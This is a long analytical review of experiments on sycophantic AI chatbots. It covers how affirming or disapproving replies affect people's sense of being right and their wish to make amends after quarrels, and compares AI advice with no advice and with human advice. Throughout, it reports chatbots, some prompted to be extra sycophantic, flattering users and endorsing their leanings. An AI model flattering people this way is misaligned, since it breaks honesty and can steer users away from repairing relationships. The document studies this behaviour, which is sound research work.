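The disapproving replies may have been less convincing in the live chats, where GPT-4o had to find fault with whatever the participant described, even if there was little to find. In the vignettes, it took its criticism from a human commenter who had found a specific fault.

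The conversations also varied, and participants could spend several turns on issues unrelated to who was right, which would shrink the difference between the groups. But they received eight replies instead of one, which should have widened it. The procedure for Study 3 also doesn't include the message that vignette participants wrote before rating themselves, so its participants may have felt less committed to the chatbot's verdict.

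Cheng and colleagues don't explain the smaller effects and tested none of these possibilities. Their adjustments for type of conflict and personal traits concern differences within Study 3, so they can't explain the gap between experiments that used different people and different quarrels. Researchers could test whether personal knowledge matters by giving each participant's written account to a stranger, who would imagine being that person and talk to the same chatbot. If the chatbot swayed the strangers more than the original participants, the likely reason would be the participants' knowledge of the conflict or their personal stake in it.

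### The same chat with a warning above it

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same screening, affirming prompt and eight-turn format with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Every participant talked to the affirming chatbot, so the experiment doesn't repeat the comparison in Study 3. Instead, the researchers varied a banner above the chat. A control group saw no banner, and the other groups read that the chatbot was AI, that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

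The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but no banner had a statistically significant effect on perceived rightness or repair intention. The estimated reductions in rightness ranged from d = 0.05 to 0.09. The researchers had decided in advance to count a banner as ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of d = 0.15. For the two explicit warnings, the intervals for rightness extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. Even a benefit of that size would be about a third of the difference between the affirming and disapproving groups in Study 3.

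The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. But participants may have already believed they were mostly in the right, and the affirming chatbot may have added little to that belief, leaving little influence for a warning to remove. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every participant received affirmation.

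### The messages to the other person

When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after disapproval from the AI, compared with 50% after affirmation. Accounts differ on which experiment produced these messages. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, places them after the live chat. If so, participants were writing to someone they knew, such as a brother or an ex.

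The researchers' own descriptions suggest that participants wrote the messages about the vignettes instead. In the article, Cheng and colleagues mention message-writing only as part of Study 2. In the preprint, the instructions for the message have a slot for the name of the "other character", and the only writing task after the live chat is the reflection on the chatbot. The instructions that the researchers gave GPT-4o for sorting the live-chat replies also include the sample sentence "My aunt raised me, not you", which fits the vignette about the 15-year-old and her birthday phone. The researchers may have adapted those instructions from an earlier analysis of the vignette messages.

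The percentages also combine apologies with admissions of fault, and the details of the analysis are in a supplement. Readers of the main text can't tell whether "I'm sorry you were upset" counted as an apology, or whether the 25-point difference comes mostly from apologies or from admissions.

The 75% and 50% figures therefore belong with the larger vignette effects and don't confirm that people who discussed their own conflicts would word an apology differently. For those conflicts, the evidence on repair is limited to ratings. At the end of the survey, the researchers told participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned and was not a real judgment of them. The procedure lists no later contact, so it is unknown whether participants acted on their stated intentions.

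### Did the chatbot leave the other person out?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirmation might reduce the wish to make amends by narrowing people's attention to themselves. Their evidence is an exploratory analysis of the chatbots' replies in Study 3. GPT-4o labeled whether each reply mentioned anyone besides the user and whether it explained why that person might see the situation differently. A remark such as "your sister may have felt left out when she heard about the party from a cousin" would presumably meet both criteria.

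The affirming chatbot offered the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the disapproving chatbot did so much more often from the second turn to the seventh. The affirming chatbot also mentioned other people less often. Two expert annotators checked 100 replies for each label. On the perspective label, they agreed with each other 85% of the time, and one agreed with GPT-4o's labels 85% of the time and the other 94%. Occasional labeling errors are unlikely to explain such large differences between the chatbots.

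The analysis concerns what the chatbots wrote. Michigan Public quotes lead researcher Myra Cheng as saying that people are "less likely to consider other people's perspectives" when an AI affirms their own, but the published list of measures for Study 3 does not include how much users thought about the other person.

The researchers cite work on meditation to connect attention with repair. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 participants. In two of them, people wrote about a time they had wronged someone, then either meditated by focusing on their breathing or did not meditate (University of Washington, *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences*, 2022). They then divided an imaginary $100 between a birthday gift for that person,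 a charity and themselves. Those who had meditated put about 17% less towards the gift than those who had not.

The analogy is reasonable, but it supports a different explanation at least as well. Hafenbrack and colleagues found that reduced guilt accounted for the effect. An affirming chatbot could also reduce guilt by telling people they did nothing wrong, however much they think about the other person. Attention to others played a part in the last experiment, in which people who had practiced loving-kindness meditation, wishing others well, were more inclined to make amends than people who had focused on their breathing. But that experiment compared two kinds of meditation, so it doesn't show that self-focus makes people less inclined to make amends than usual.

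A more basic problem with inferring the cause from the replies is that the system prompts changed the verdict, the reasons for it and the space given to the other person all at once. A chatbot instructed to find the user's behavior unacceptable has to explain what was wrong with it, and in a quarrel that usually means describing how the behavior affected someone else. The mentions of the other person could have made participants more willing to repair the relationship, or they could have been a by-product of a verdict that would have had the same effect without them.

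Comparing chats within each group wouldn't settle it either. Participants who were already worried about the sister might both steer the chatbot towards mentioning her and be keener to apologize. Researchers would have to vary the verdict and the perspective separately. In the example of Nora, who canceled dinner with her partner's parents, one affirming reply would tell her only that staying at home was reasonable. Another would add that Ilan had to sit through the evening explaining her absence. Two disapproving replies would differ in the same way. If the added sentence raised repair intention under both verdicts, that would directly support the narrowing hypothesis. The nearest test so far counts against it. In a later experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a conversation with an affirming chatbot did not reduce perspective-taking or increase blame of the other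 person, compared with a neutral one.

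## Does affirmation do the harm, or does disapproval do the good?

Cheng and colleagues compared affirming AI replies only with disapproving ones. The two groups' prosocial intentions clearly differed, but the experiments can't show which kind of reply changed them. The title of their *Science* article, according to which sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions", is therefore no better supported than "Disapproving AI increases prosocial intentions" would be.

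The answer affects how developers should fix the problem. If affirmation makes people less willing to apologize, developers could help by training chatbots to stop telling users they were right. But if affirmation doesn't change that willingness and disapproval increases it, this training would achieve very little. Developers would instead have to build chatbots that tell users they were wrong, which would be unfair to users who weren't.

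### Dividing half a point

In Study 3, the live chats about real conflicts, repair intention averaged about 4.7 in the disapproving group and 4.2 in the affirming group.

A neutral group would have had its own average, N. The gap then splits into two parts:

4.7 − 4.2 = (4.7 − N) + (N − 4.2)

The experiment measured only the sum of how much disapproval raised repair intention and how much affirmation lowered it.

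| If a neutral group had averaged | Disapproval raised repair intention by | Affirmation lowered it by |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three rows fit the published data equally well. N could also lie outside this range, because some people become more stubborn when scolded, and the disapproving chatbot may have made participants less willing to apologize than a neutral one would have. If N were 5.0, disapproval would have lowered repair intention by 0.3 points and affirmation by 0.8.

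The same uncertainty applies to perceived rightness and to the larger differences in the vignette experiments.

Cheng and colleagues report a 10% decrease in repair intention, using the disapproving group's average as the baseline. With the affirming group's average as the baseline, the same answers show that disapproval increased repair intention by about 12%. Reporting only the decrease treats disapproval as normal and hides the uncertainty about whether affirmation lowered repair intention or disapproval raised it.

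### Why the experiments had no neutral group

Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because people often took them as implicit approval. They explain in their preprint that this can happen when a user writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the model offers suggestions without questioning X. If Nora asked how to get Ilan talking again and the chatbot suggested cooking him a meal, she might conclude that she had done nothing wrong by canceling on his parents.

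A labeling exercise in the preprint supports part of this explanation. Cheng and colleagues had two trained students sort 800 replies into four categories: explicitly affirming, implicitly affirming, neutral and non-affirming. The students agreed on only 49% of the replies, and most of their disagreements were about whether a reply was neutral or implicitly affirming. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers considered only the choice between explicitly affirming and non-affirming. The students' disagreement shows that the line between neutral and implicitly affirming replies is blurry. But they were judging replies to strangers, so the exercise doesn't show that people with a quarrel of their own take neutral replies as approval.

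The explanation is a good reason not to treat a neutral reply as completely free of affirmation, but a weaker reason to leave out the neutral-reply group. An experiment can measure how people respond to a neutral reply whether or not they find it approving.

It also hints at how a neutral group would have answered. If neutral replies come across as approval, people who get them should answer much like people who get affirming ones. N would then be close to 4.2, and nearly the whole gap would lie between the neutral and disapproving replies. That result could mean that disapproval does the good, or that neutral replies do about as much harm as affirming ones. Researchers would need a group that got no advice to tell these explanations apart.

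Researchers can also ask people whether a neutral chatbot seemed to take their side. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants rate how much their chatbot had validated them, explicitly and implicitly, and how much it had challenged them. They report that the chatbots behaved as intended. In a separate study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral chatbot. The affirming one got much higher ratings for esteem support (d = 0.73), which covers validation and recognition of a person's strengths. The neutral chatbot may still have seemed mildly approving, but people experienced the two differently, so it is possible to build a usable neutral condition, even if it isn't perfect.

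### Do people blame the other person more?

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the missing comparison. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both this paper and the *Science* article, so the two papers don't come from rival research groups.

The researchers found that people who used an affirming chatbot for three weeks were less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used a neutral one. This may have been because participants who discussed conflicts with the affirming chatbot came away with a worse opinion of the other people involved. To test this, the researchers ran a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people. A single affirming conversation did not increase blame or reduce perspective-taking compared with a neutral one.

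The article reports this in a footnote without averages, effect sizes or confidence intervals, so the finding may mean only that the differences were not statistically significant. Given the number of participants, the researchers had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.17 if they divided participants evenly between the two chatbots. They would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one on repair intention in Study 3 (about d = 0.26), but would have missed an effect half that size about four times in ten.

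The result is more striking because Ibrahim and colleagues designed their neutral chatbot to present multiple perspectives. Its users had probably read something about how the other person might see the conflict, which should have given them an advantage in perspective-taking over people whose chatbot simply agreed with them. Any advantage was too small for the study to detect.

This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, partly because the two papers measure different things. Blame and perspective-taking concern the other person, whereas the question about perceived rightness is only about "your behavior in this situation", as Ibrahim and colleagues word it in their warning-label experiment. Nora could become surer that staying at home was fine and still think Ilan had good reason to be upset.

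The comparisons also differ. If disapproval is what changes people's minds, an affirming chatbot will look harmful compared with a disapproving one but harmless compared with a neutral one, even on the same outcome. Researchers would have to measure all of these outcomes after affirming, neutral and disapproving conversations to find out which difference matters.

The evidence on blame and perspective-taking suggests that one affirming conversation does little or no harm compared with a neutral one. It does not show whether a disapproving conversation would do any good.

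Later summaries can blur this distinction. In the introduction to the warning-label paper, Ibrahim and colleagues cite both papers as showing that affirming AI, compared with "a non-sycophantic baseline", increases trust and reduces willingness to act prosocially. The baseline was mainly a neutral chatbot in one paper and a disapproving chatbot in the other, and the evidence for reduced willingness comes from the comparison with the disapproving one.

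### Do people become surer that they were right?

A neutral comparison is available for a related outcome, though not for perceived rightness itself. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group without one. The challenging chatbot had the same basic instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange in which a user tells the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. The study used topics where validation could do damage, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

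People who talked to the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than people who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who talked to the neutral one. With about 340 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference smaller than about d = 0.2 between the affirming and neutral groups. A challenging chatbot also isn't quite the same as a disapproving one. Asking someone about a weak point in their story may be more or less persuasive than telling them that the whole thing was unacceptable.

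Another result from the same paper points the other way. In the study of 391 people, those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated it higher on certainty than those who talked to the neutral one rated theirs (d = 0.39). Certainty here meant confidence and clarity about what to do next, which isn't the same as believing one was in the right. Nora could be clear that her next step is to ring Ilan's parents and apologise. Still, the result suggests that affirmation can have an effect of its own.

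Research on politics offers some support for this. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Rathje and colleagues, as evidence that a single conversation with an affirming chatbot can make people's political views more extreme. If affirmation can do this to a political opinion, it might do the same to someone's opinion of their own conduct. But a chatbot discussing immigration or taxes can supply facts and arguments the user has never heard. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account to work from, so it has less to add to their case.

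The evidence leans towards disapproval accounting for a good part of the one-point difference in perceived rightness in Study 3. People who describe their own quarrel have probably already found reasons for what they did, so an affirming chatbot can change their minds less than a disapproving one can. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a measure of general certainty across many topics, not on ratings of who was right in a conflict. The evidence also doesn't show exactly how much each effect contributes, and affirmation could still account for a few tenths of a point.

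### Do people become less willing to make amends?

The evidence doesn't indicate whether affirmation reduces people's intention to repair a relationship or disapproval increases it. The only direct measurements come from comparisons of affirmation with disapproval and from the warning-label experiment, in which every participant talked to an affirming chatbot.

Some indirect evidence suggests that affirmation does part of the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues analyzed the advice people received in the three-week study and found that the affirming chatbot's advice was less prosocial and more self-focused than that of the other two. People also reported stronger intentions to act on it. Someone who gets less considerate advice and is keener to follow it may well apologize less. The chatbots in Study 3 could suggest an action only if the user asked about one, which left little room for advice to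 have this effect, so affirmation could matter more in everyday use than it did in that experiment.

Affirmation may also make people feel that they have talked enough. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the affirming chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (d = 0.26). They also expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). Because the comparison chatbot was neutral, disapproval can't explain these differences. But participants were thinking of someone they would normally go to for advice, who may have had nothing to do with the problem. Feeling less need to talk to a friend about a quarrel is also different from feeling less need to apologize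 to a partner.

The other half of the question is whether a chatbot could increase repair intention without telling people they were wrong. In the warning-label paper, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could include multiple perspectives, or ask questions that help users reason through the situation before it validates anything. Before giving Nora an opinion, for example, it might ask her when she first knew she was too tired to go, and what Ilan had to tell his parents. The researchers call for tests of proposed fixes.

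*ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that helps couples reflect on a conflict without giving a verdict. Ten couples, with an average age of about 23, revisited an argument they had had by text message more than a week earlier. An AI model turned the argument into a scene with two pixel-art figures and added thought bubbles guessing what each person had been feeling when they wrote their messages. Each partner corrected the guesses about their own feelings and then edited the guesses about the other's, without seeing what the other was writing. Afterwards they watched the finished scene together and compared what each had felt with what the other had assumed.

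The participants rated themselves on several 7-point scales before and after the session, which lasted about an hour:

| Scale | Median before | Median after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict engagement | 5.00 | 6.12 | 0.064 |
| Perspective-taking | 5.00 | 5.75 | 0.056 |
| Confidence about the partner's perspective | 4.17 | 5.33 | 0.001 |
| Empathic concern | 5.83 | 6.33 | 0.001 |

None of these scales measures repair intention. The closest is conflict engagement, which combines reflection on the conflict with readiness to approach it. Its median rose by more than a point, but only 10 of the 20 participants scored higher than before, and the change was not statistically significant.

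Even the significant changes are weak evidence of what the AI contributed, because the study had no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as exploratory rather than as evidence of cause. Participants answered the first questionnaire just after rereading the fight, which may have temporarily lowered their scores. Before the second, they went through the argument with their partner and discussed where they had misread each other. Couples who reviewed their old messages together without AI might have improved as much. Both partners had also agreed to take part, so they were probably more willing than most couples to work on the relationship.

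The AI's guesses could also make matters worse. One participant felt that they made the conflict sound more severe than it had been.

The interviews do suggest why a balanced reply from an ordinary chatbot might achieve less than this system. One woman had read her partner's message "let's cool down for a bit" as the start of a long silence, and learned during the session that he had meant a short pause. A chatbot that had heard only her account couldn't have told her that. Zhang and colleagues also cite 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, in which people judged others more accurately after learning those people's perspectives directly, but not after trying to imagine them. A neutral chatbot advising Nora can only guess how Ilan feels. It may still remind her that he has a side, which could be enough to prompt an apology.

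Settling the question for repair intention would require a large experiment. Suppose affirmation accounts for half of the gap in Study 3, or about a quarter of a point. If Cheng and colleagues had added a neutral group of 400 people, the same size as each of their other two groups, they would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting that difference. For an 80% chance, they would need more than 900 people in each group, or around 2,800 in all. For perceived rightness, half of the gap is larger, at half a point, and the ratings vary less, so a neutral group of 400 would almost certainly have been enough.

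## Are people worse off than if they had asked no one, or a friend?

On the night after the canceled dinner, Nora could have told no one or called a friend. These are the usual alternatives to asking a chatbot, so they are a fairer comparison than a chatbot instructed to disapprove. Cheng and colleagues tested neither. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without a chatbot in their three-week study, but they studied advice-seeking and social life over time rather than judgments about one conflict.

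In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared AI advice with no advice for other kinds of decisions. They found that an ordinary chatbot mostly argued for what people were already inclined to do, yet moved them slightly away from it. They also criticize the experiments on conflicts, because comparing an affirming chatbot with a disapproving one doesn't show how using AI differs from deciding without it. The criticism is sound, since someone left alone with a grievance also goes over it, usually from one side, and may end up just as sure of being right as someone a chatbot has affirmed.

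### Ten decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. They took almost the whole set from an earlier study by other economists, so they couldn't pick decisions that were likely to give a striking result. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Eight involved a moral or social trade-off:

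- In the *dictator game*, the participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers double whatever the participant sends, but there is a 10% chance that the money is lost.
- In the *public goods game*, three strangers have $3 each and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 20% and the three split it equally, so each dollar returns only 40 cents to the person who gave it.
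- In the disclosure game, a financial adviser knows that an investment is poor, earns more if the customer overrates it, and has to choose whether to reveal its quality.

The researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision per participant, so most choices could cost or earn people real money, though a few were hypothetical.

Participants read about a decision and stated which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. Each person went through all three conditions on different decisions. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes and began with a prepared message, which participants could edit, describing the decision and their leaning. The two chatbots had the same instructions except for one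 sentence, which told the more sycophantic one to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The main outcome is the gap between the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions. In an invented example, people leaning towards generosity in the dictator game send $2 on average without a chat and the others send $0.50, a gap of $1.50. If a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes each group further in its own direction, the gap widens, which the researchers call *divergence*. If the chatbot draws people back from their leanings, the gap narrows, which they call *convergence*. To combine results from different decisions, they measured all gaps in standard deviations.

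| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that favored the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap in choices, all 30 decisions | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gap in choices, 8 moral or social decisions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Gap in confidence about which direction was right | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both groups moving towards the middle by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chat. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.04, so any divergence was probably small. But the results for the two chatbots differed clearly from each other, so the added sycophancy did affect participants, canceling the convergence that the ordinary chatbot had produced.

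The figure of 0.22 is probably somewhat too high. Three of the decisions offered only two options, so random changes of mind alone would narrow the gap, because someone who already chooses the option they leaned towards can only move away from it. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with participants' certainty about the better option, the convergence fell to about 0.13 but remained statistically significant.

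As the last row of the table shows, the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence by 0.12 standard deviations relative to no chat. People became surer that their leaning was right but didn't act on it any more strongly. A chatbot might likewise make Nora surer that she was right to stay at home without affecting whether she apologizes, although choices about $3 are only a rough guide to how people act in a quarrel.

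### What experts expected, and how ordinary the chatbot was

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked for forecasts. About 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic. Assuming that it was, 82.3% expected it to push people apart, and only 10.0% expected convergence at least as large as the experiment found. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that asking about sycophancy before choices may have made the researchers more pessimistic.

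The experts expected divergence in every type of decision in the study, which answers the objection that nobody worries about flattery when the subject is savings accounts or shared funds. Those who made separate forecasts for each decision expected more divergence in the moral and social decisions than in the rest.

The result would also mean little if the "ordinary" chatbot had been unusually restrained, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages, one for each leaning in each decision, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All the models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic version. Sycophancy has not risen or fallen significantly since 2024. Participants in the experiment didn't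 prefer the more sycophantic version.

The ordinary chatbot was therefore typical, at least in its first replies about economic decisions. But models may behave differently when the user describes a fight with a sister. Counting arguments for and against a plan also doesn't test whether a model says someone is not at fault when other people blame them.

### How expected flattery could cancel out

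Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple mathematical model of why a chatbot that takes everyone's side would bring people closer together. In it, the chatbot has some information about the best choice but biases its advice towards the user's leaning. Users know roughly how much bias to expect, subtract it, and combine what is left with their own opinion.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have to decide how much of $100 to give away. Ana leans towards $80 and Ben towards $20, so they start $60 apart. The chatbot has information that points to $50, but it shades its advice by $10 towards each person's leaning, recommending $60 to Ana and $40 to Ben. Both expect this and correct the advice back to $50. If they give the corrected advice and their own opinion equal weight, Ana gives $65 and Ben gives $35. The table shows how the result changes with the shading and with the correction.

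| Shading by the chatbot | Shading that users expect | Ana gives | Ben gives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | $80 | $20 | $60 |
| $10 | $10 | $65 | $35 | $30 |
| $10 | $0 | $70 | $30 | $40 |
| $40 | $10 | $80 | $20 | $60 |
| $50 | $10 | $85 | $15 | $70 |

Flattery has no effect when users expect it. If the chatbot shaded its advice by $25 and both users knew it, they would still end up $30 apart. Only flattery beyond what they expect moves them towards their own leanings. In the fourth row, Ana hears $90, subtracts $10 and concludes that the chatbot agrees with her, and Ben does the same in the other direction. Neither changes position, much like the participants who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot. Shading the advice even more would drive them further apart. Users who expect no flattery still converge when the chatbot is ordinary, but by less.

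One result fits the last prediction. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations after talking to the ordinary chatbot, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less often. Weekly users may have learned to discount flattery, but they could also differ from less frequent users in many other ways.

Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that information caused the convergence. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on decisions with a correct answer, and convergence was stronger in conversations where it stated more facts. Convergence wasn't stronger in longer chats, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation. Praise didn't seem to make criticism easier to accept either. These comparisons between conversations show only correlations, because participants influenced what the chatbot wrote.

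It is less clear that people discount flattery in a quarrel. Stanford University reports that participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the affirming and disapproving AI as equally objective. Had they been correcting for flattery, they might have rated the affirming AI lower. But the disapproving AI was just as biased in the other direction, so they may have discounted both. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, thinks users know that AI flatters them but don't realize how this affects them. If he is right, the model's central assumption fails, because people can only correct for an influence if they know how large it is.

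In the warning-label experiment, no banner clearly affected how right participants thought they were, but this doesn't settle the matter. Participants may have already corrected for the flattery, or they may have been unable to use the warning.

### Choices that affect other people

The published estimates for the moral and social decisions give no sign that flattery made people more selfish. In six of the eight decisions, a higher answer was the more generous, cooperative or honest one, and the estimates show no shift towards lower answers with either chatbot. (The exceptions were the price of a carbon offset and support for a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation.) People who leaned low gave answers about 0.10 standard deviations higher after talking to the ordinary chatbot, though this was only marginally significant, and those who leaned high barely changed their answers.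 The more sycophantic chatbot made people who leaned high answer 0.14 standard deviations higher still, so it also encouraged leanings that were mostly towards generosity.

In these eight decisions alone, the convergence of 0.07 is not distinguishable from zero, with an interval from about −0.21 to 0.07. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.22, so some divergence is possible. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and the others, but with intervals this wide they could easily have missed one.

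A second experiment used larger stakes. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*) entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Participants discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 or with another participant, or got no advice.

On average, people pledged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. The difference between AI and no advice was £4.60, and the published statistics imply an interval from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. The study therefore doesn't show that AI advice made people less generous, but it doesn't rule out a considerable drop either. People in the two advice groups also named an amount before their chat, while those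 without advice went straight to the final decision, so naming an amount early could explain some of any difference. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem by first asking everyone which way they were leaning.

### From a shared fund to a shared home

These experiments improve on the research on conflicts by including people who got no advice and by recording choices with real consequences instead of agreement with statements such as "I should apologize". Their results are also some evidence that not every chatbot that flatters people makes them behave worse. When prompted to be sycophantic, GPT-4o, the model used for the live chats in Study 3, slightly narrowed the gap in choices compared with no chat.

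However, none of the decisions concerned someone the participant knew. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects in matters closer to people's identity, and cite Cheng and colleagues on conflict and Rathje and colleagues on politics as suggestive evidence. They report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, though models explicitly prompted to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes shifted those attitudes.

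One reason to expect a difference is that the chatbot could teach people something useful in many of the 30 decisions. In one published chat about the public goods game, a participant leaned towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot called the reluctance sensible but also worked out the payoffs and suggested a moderate contribution, and the participant put in $1.61 of the $3. Another participant complained to the more sycophantic chatbot about being let down by others, received sympathy, and put in nothing. The researchers chose these chats as illustrations, so they don't show what was typical, but the first shows how an agreeable chatbot can still give someone a reason to reconsider. A chatbot advising Nora can't calculate how hurt Ilan is, so it may have much less information to offset the flattery.

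People also have more to protect in a quarrel than in an experiment about a shared fund. Participants had read about the fund only a minute earlier, so their reputations didn't depend on their first inclination. Nora has already acted, and admitting a mistake would change how she sees herself.

The greatest difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot supported whatever people were inclined to do, so it encouraged generous people to be generous. By contrast, a chatbot that tells Nora she did nothing wrong gives her a reason not to apologize, even if she was inclined to.

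People's intentions can converge because some of them become less willing to make amends. Suppose two people have each canceled on a partner's parents, and they rate their intention to make amends at 6 and 3 out of 7. A chatbot tells both that they did nothing wrong, and the first drops to 4 while the second stays at 3. The gap has narrowed from three points to one, which is convergence by the economists' measure, but only because the first person is less willing to make amends. Researchers running an experiment on quarrels would therefore have to report which way each group moved, as well as the gap between them.

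For ordinary decisions, typical AI advice doesn't seem to leave people more entrenched than no advice, and it may help a little. Its effect on quarrels is still uncertain. A chatbot might make someone like Nora less likely to apologize than if she had thought about it overnight, or it might remind her of something she hadn't considered.

### Would a friend have been any stricter?

A friend might also tell Nora she did nothing wrong. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng raised this problem with comparing the models to online commenters. Meng accepts that affirming replies reduced people's willingness to make amends. But in a passage Simanaitis quotes, Meng points out that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically", and warns that less sycophantic AI could seem less empathetic and less usable.

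In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues argue that the right comparison depends on the role people want AI to play, such as adviser, neutral outsider, editor or assistant. They defend their comparison with outsiders by arguing that people often see AI as external and objective. Loyalty, reputation and lasting social consequences may influence the advice of people close to the user, and the researchers leave open whether that advice would differ from the AI's more or less than outsiders' advice does.

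The human responses that Cheng and colleagues report don't come from users' friends. Comparing a chatbot with them is useful for someone who wants an impartial opinion, but it doesn't show whether she would have been better off asking a friend. If friends side with the user nine times in ten, a chatbot could affirm users far more often than strangers do and still less often than friends do.

Maier and colleagues similarly object that most of the human data came from Reddit, where arguing is the norm, and they cite work by Luo and colleagues showing that people's advice also often matches the asker's opinion. Maier and colleagues' own experiment better compares how often human and AI advisers affirm, because both had similar instructions and held live conversations about the same decision. They sorted the transcripts using prompts from the study by Cheng and colleagues.

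The AI explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, who were strangers to the user. Each openly challenged the user in at most 3% of conversations. The affirmation rates include implicit affirmation, so they are not directly comparable with the 39% for human advisers in Study 1.

The AI was twice as affirming as the human advisers, but this didn't lead to noticeably different donations, perhaps because their recommendations were so similar. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the AI directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it settled near the users' own preferences, which Maier and colleagues interpret as accommodating them.

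The human advisers were not much like friends, though, and nobody's relationship was at stake. The advisers were anonymous and wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. Over a third of the people who talked to a human adviser didn't believe they were talking to a human, although the donation results were the same among those who did believe it.

The comparison with friends depends both on how often they affirm and on whether their affirmation has a different effect from an AI's. Study 2b suggests that affirmation can still do harm when people believe it comes from a human, but the supposed human adviser was a stranger. A friend may know Ilan, remember that Nora also canceled on his parents last spring, and ask her next week whether she ever called them. This history and continued contact could make a friend's affirmation more persuasive, or make the friend less willing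 to give it.

The closest experimental evidence on supportive outsiders concerns the person who was wronged. Eaton, Struthers and Santelli (2006), in *The Mediating Role of Perceptual Validation in the Repentance–Forgiveness Process*, studied why repentance makes people more forgiving. In two studies, people who received an expression of repentance felt more strongly that others confirmed their view of what had happened, and this feeling was associated with more forgiveness. In the second, a third party's acknowledgment of the wrong also increased forgiveness.

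If Ilan's friend acknowledged that Nora had treated him badly, he might find it easier to forgive her. But the friend could also make him angrier by going further and saying that she always does this. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't cover Ilan's position, because they asked participants about their own fault. Some people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel were wronged, like Ilan, rather than at fault, like Nora, and being told they are right could be a step towards making up.

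## Why do people trust an affirming adviser and want to return to it?

In all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who got an affirming reply rated it more highly than people who got a disapproving one rated theirs. They also trusted the adviser more and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. The table gives these differences in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

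| Rating | Study 2a (vignette) | Study 2b (vignette) | Study 3 (live chat) | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | 9–15% |
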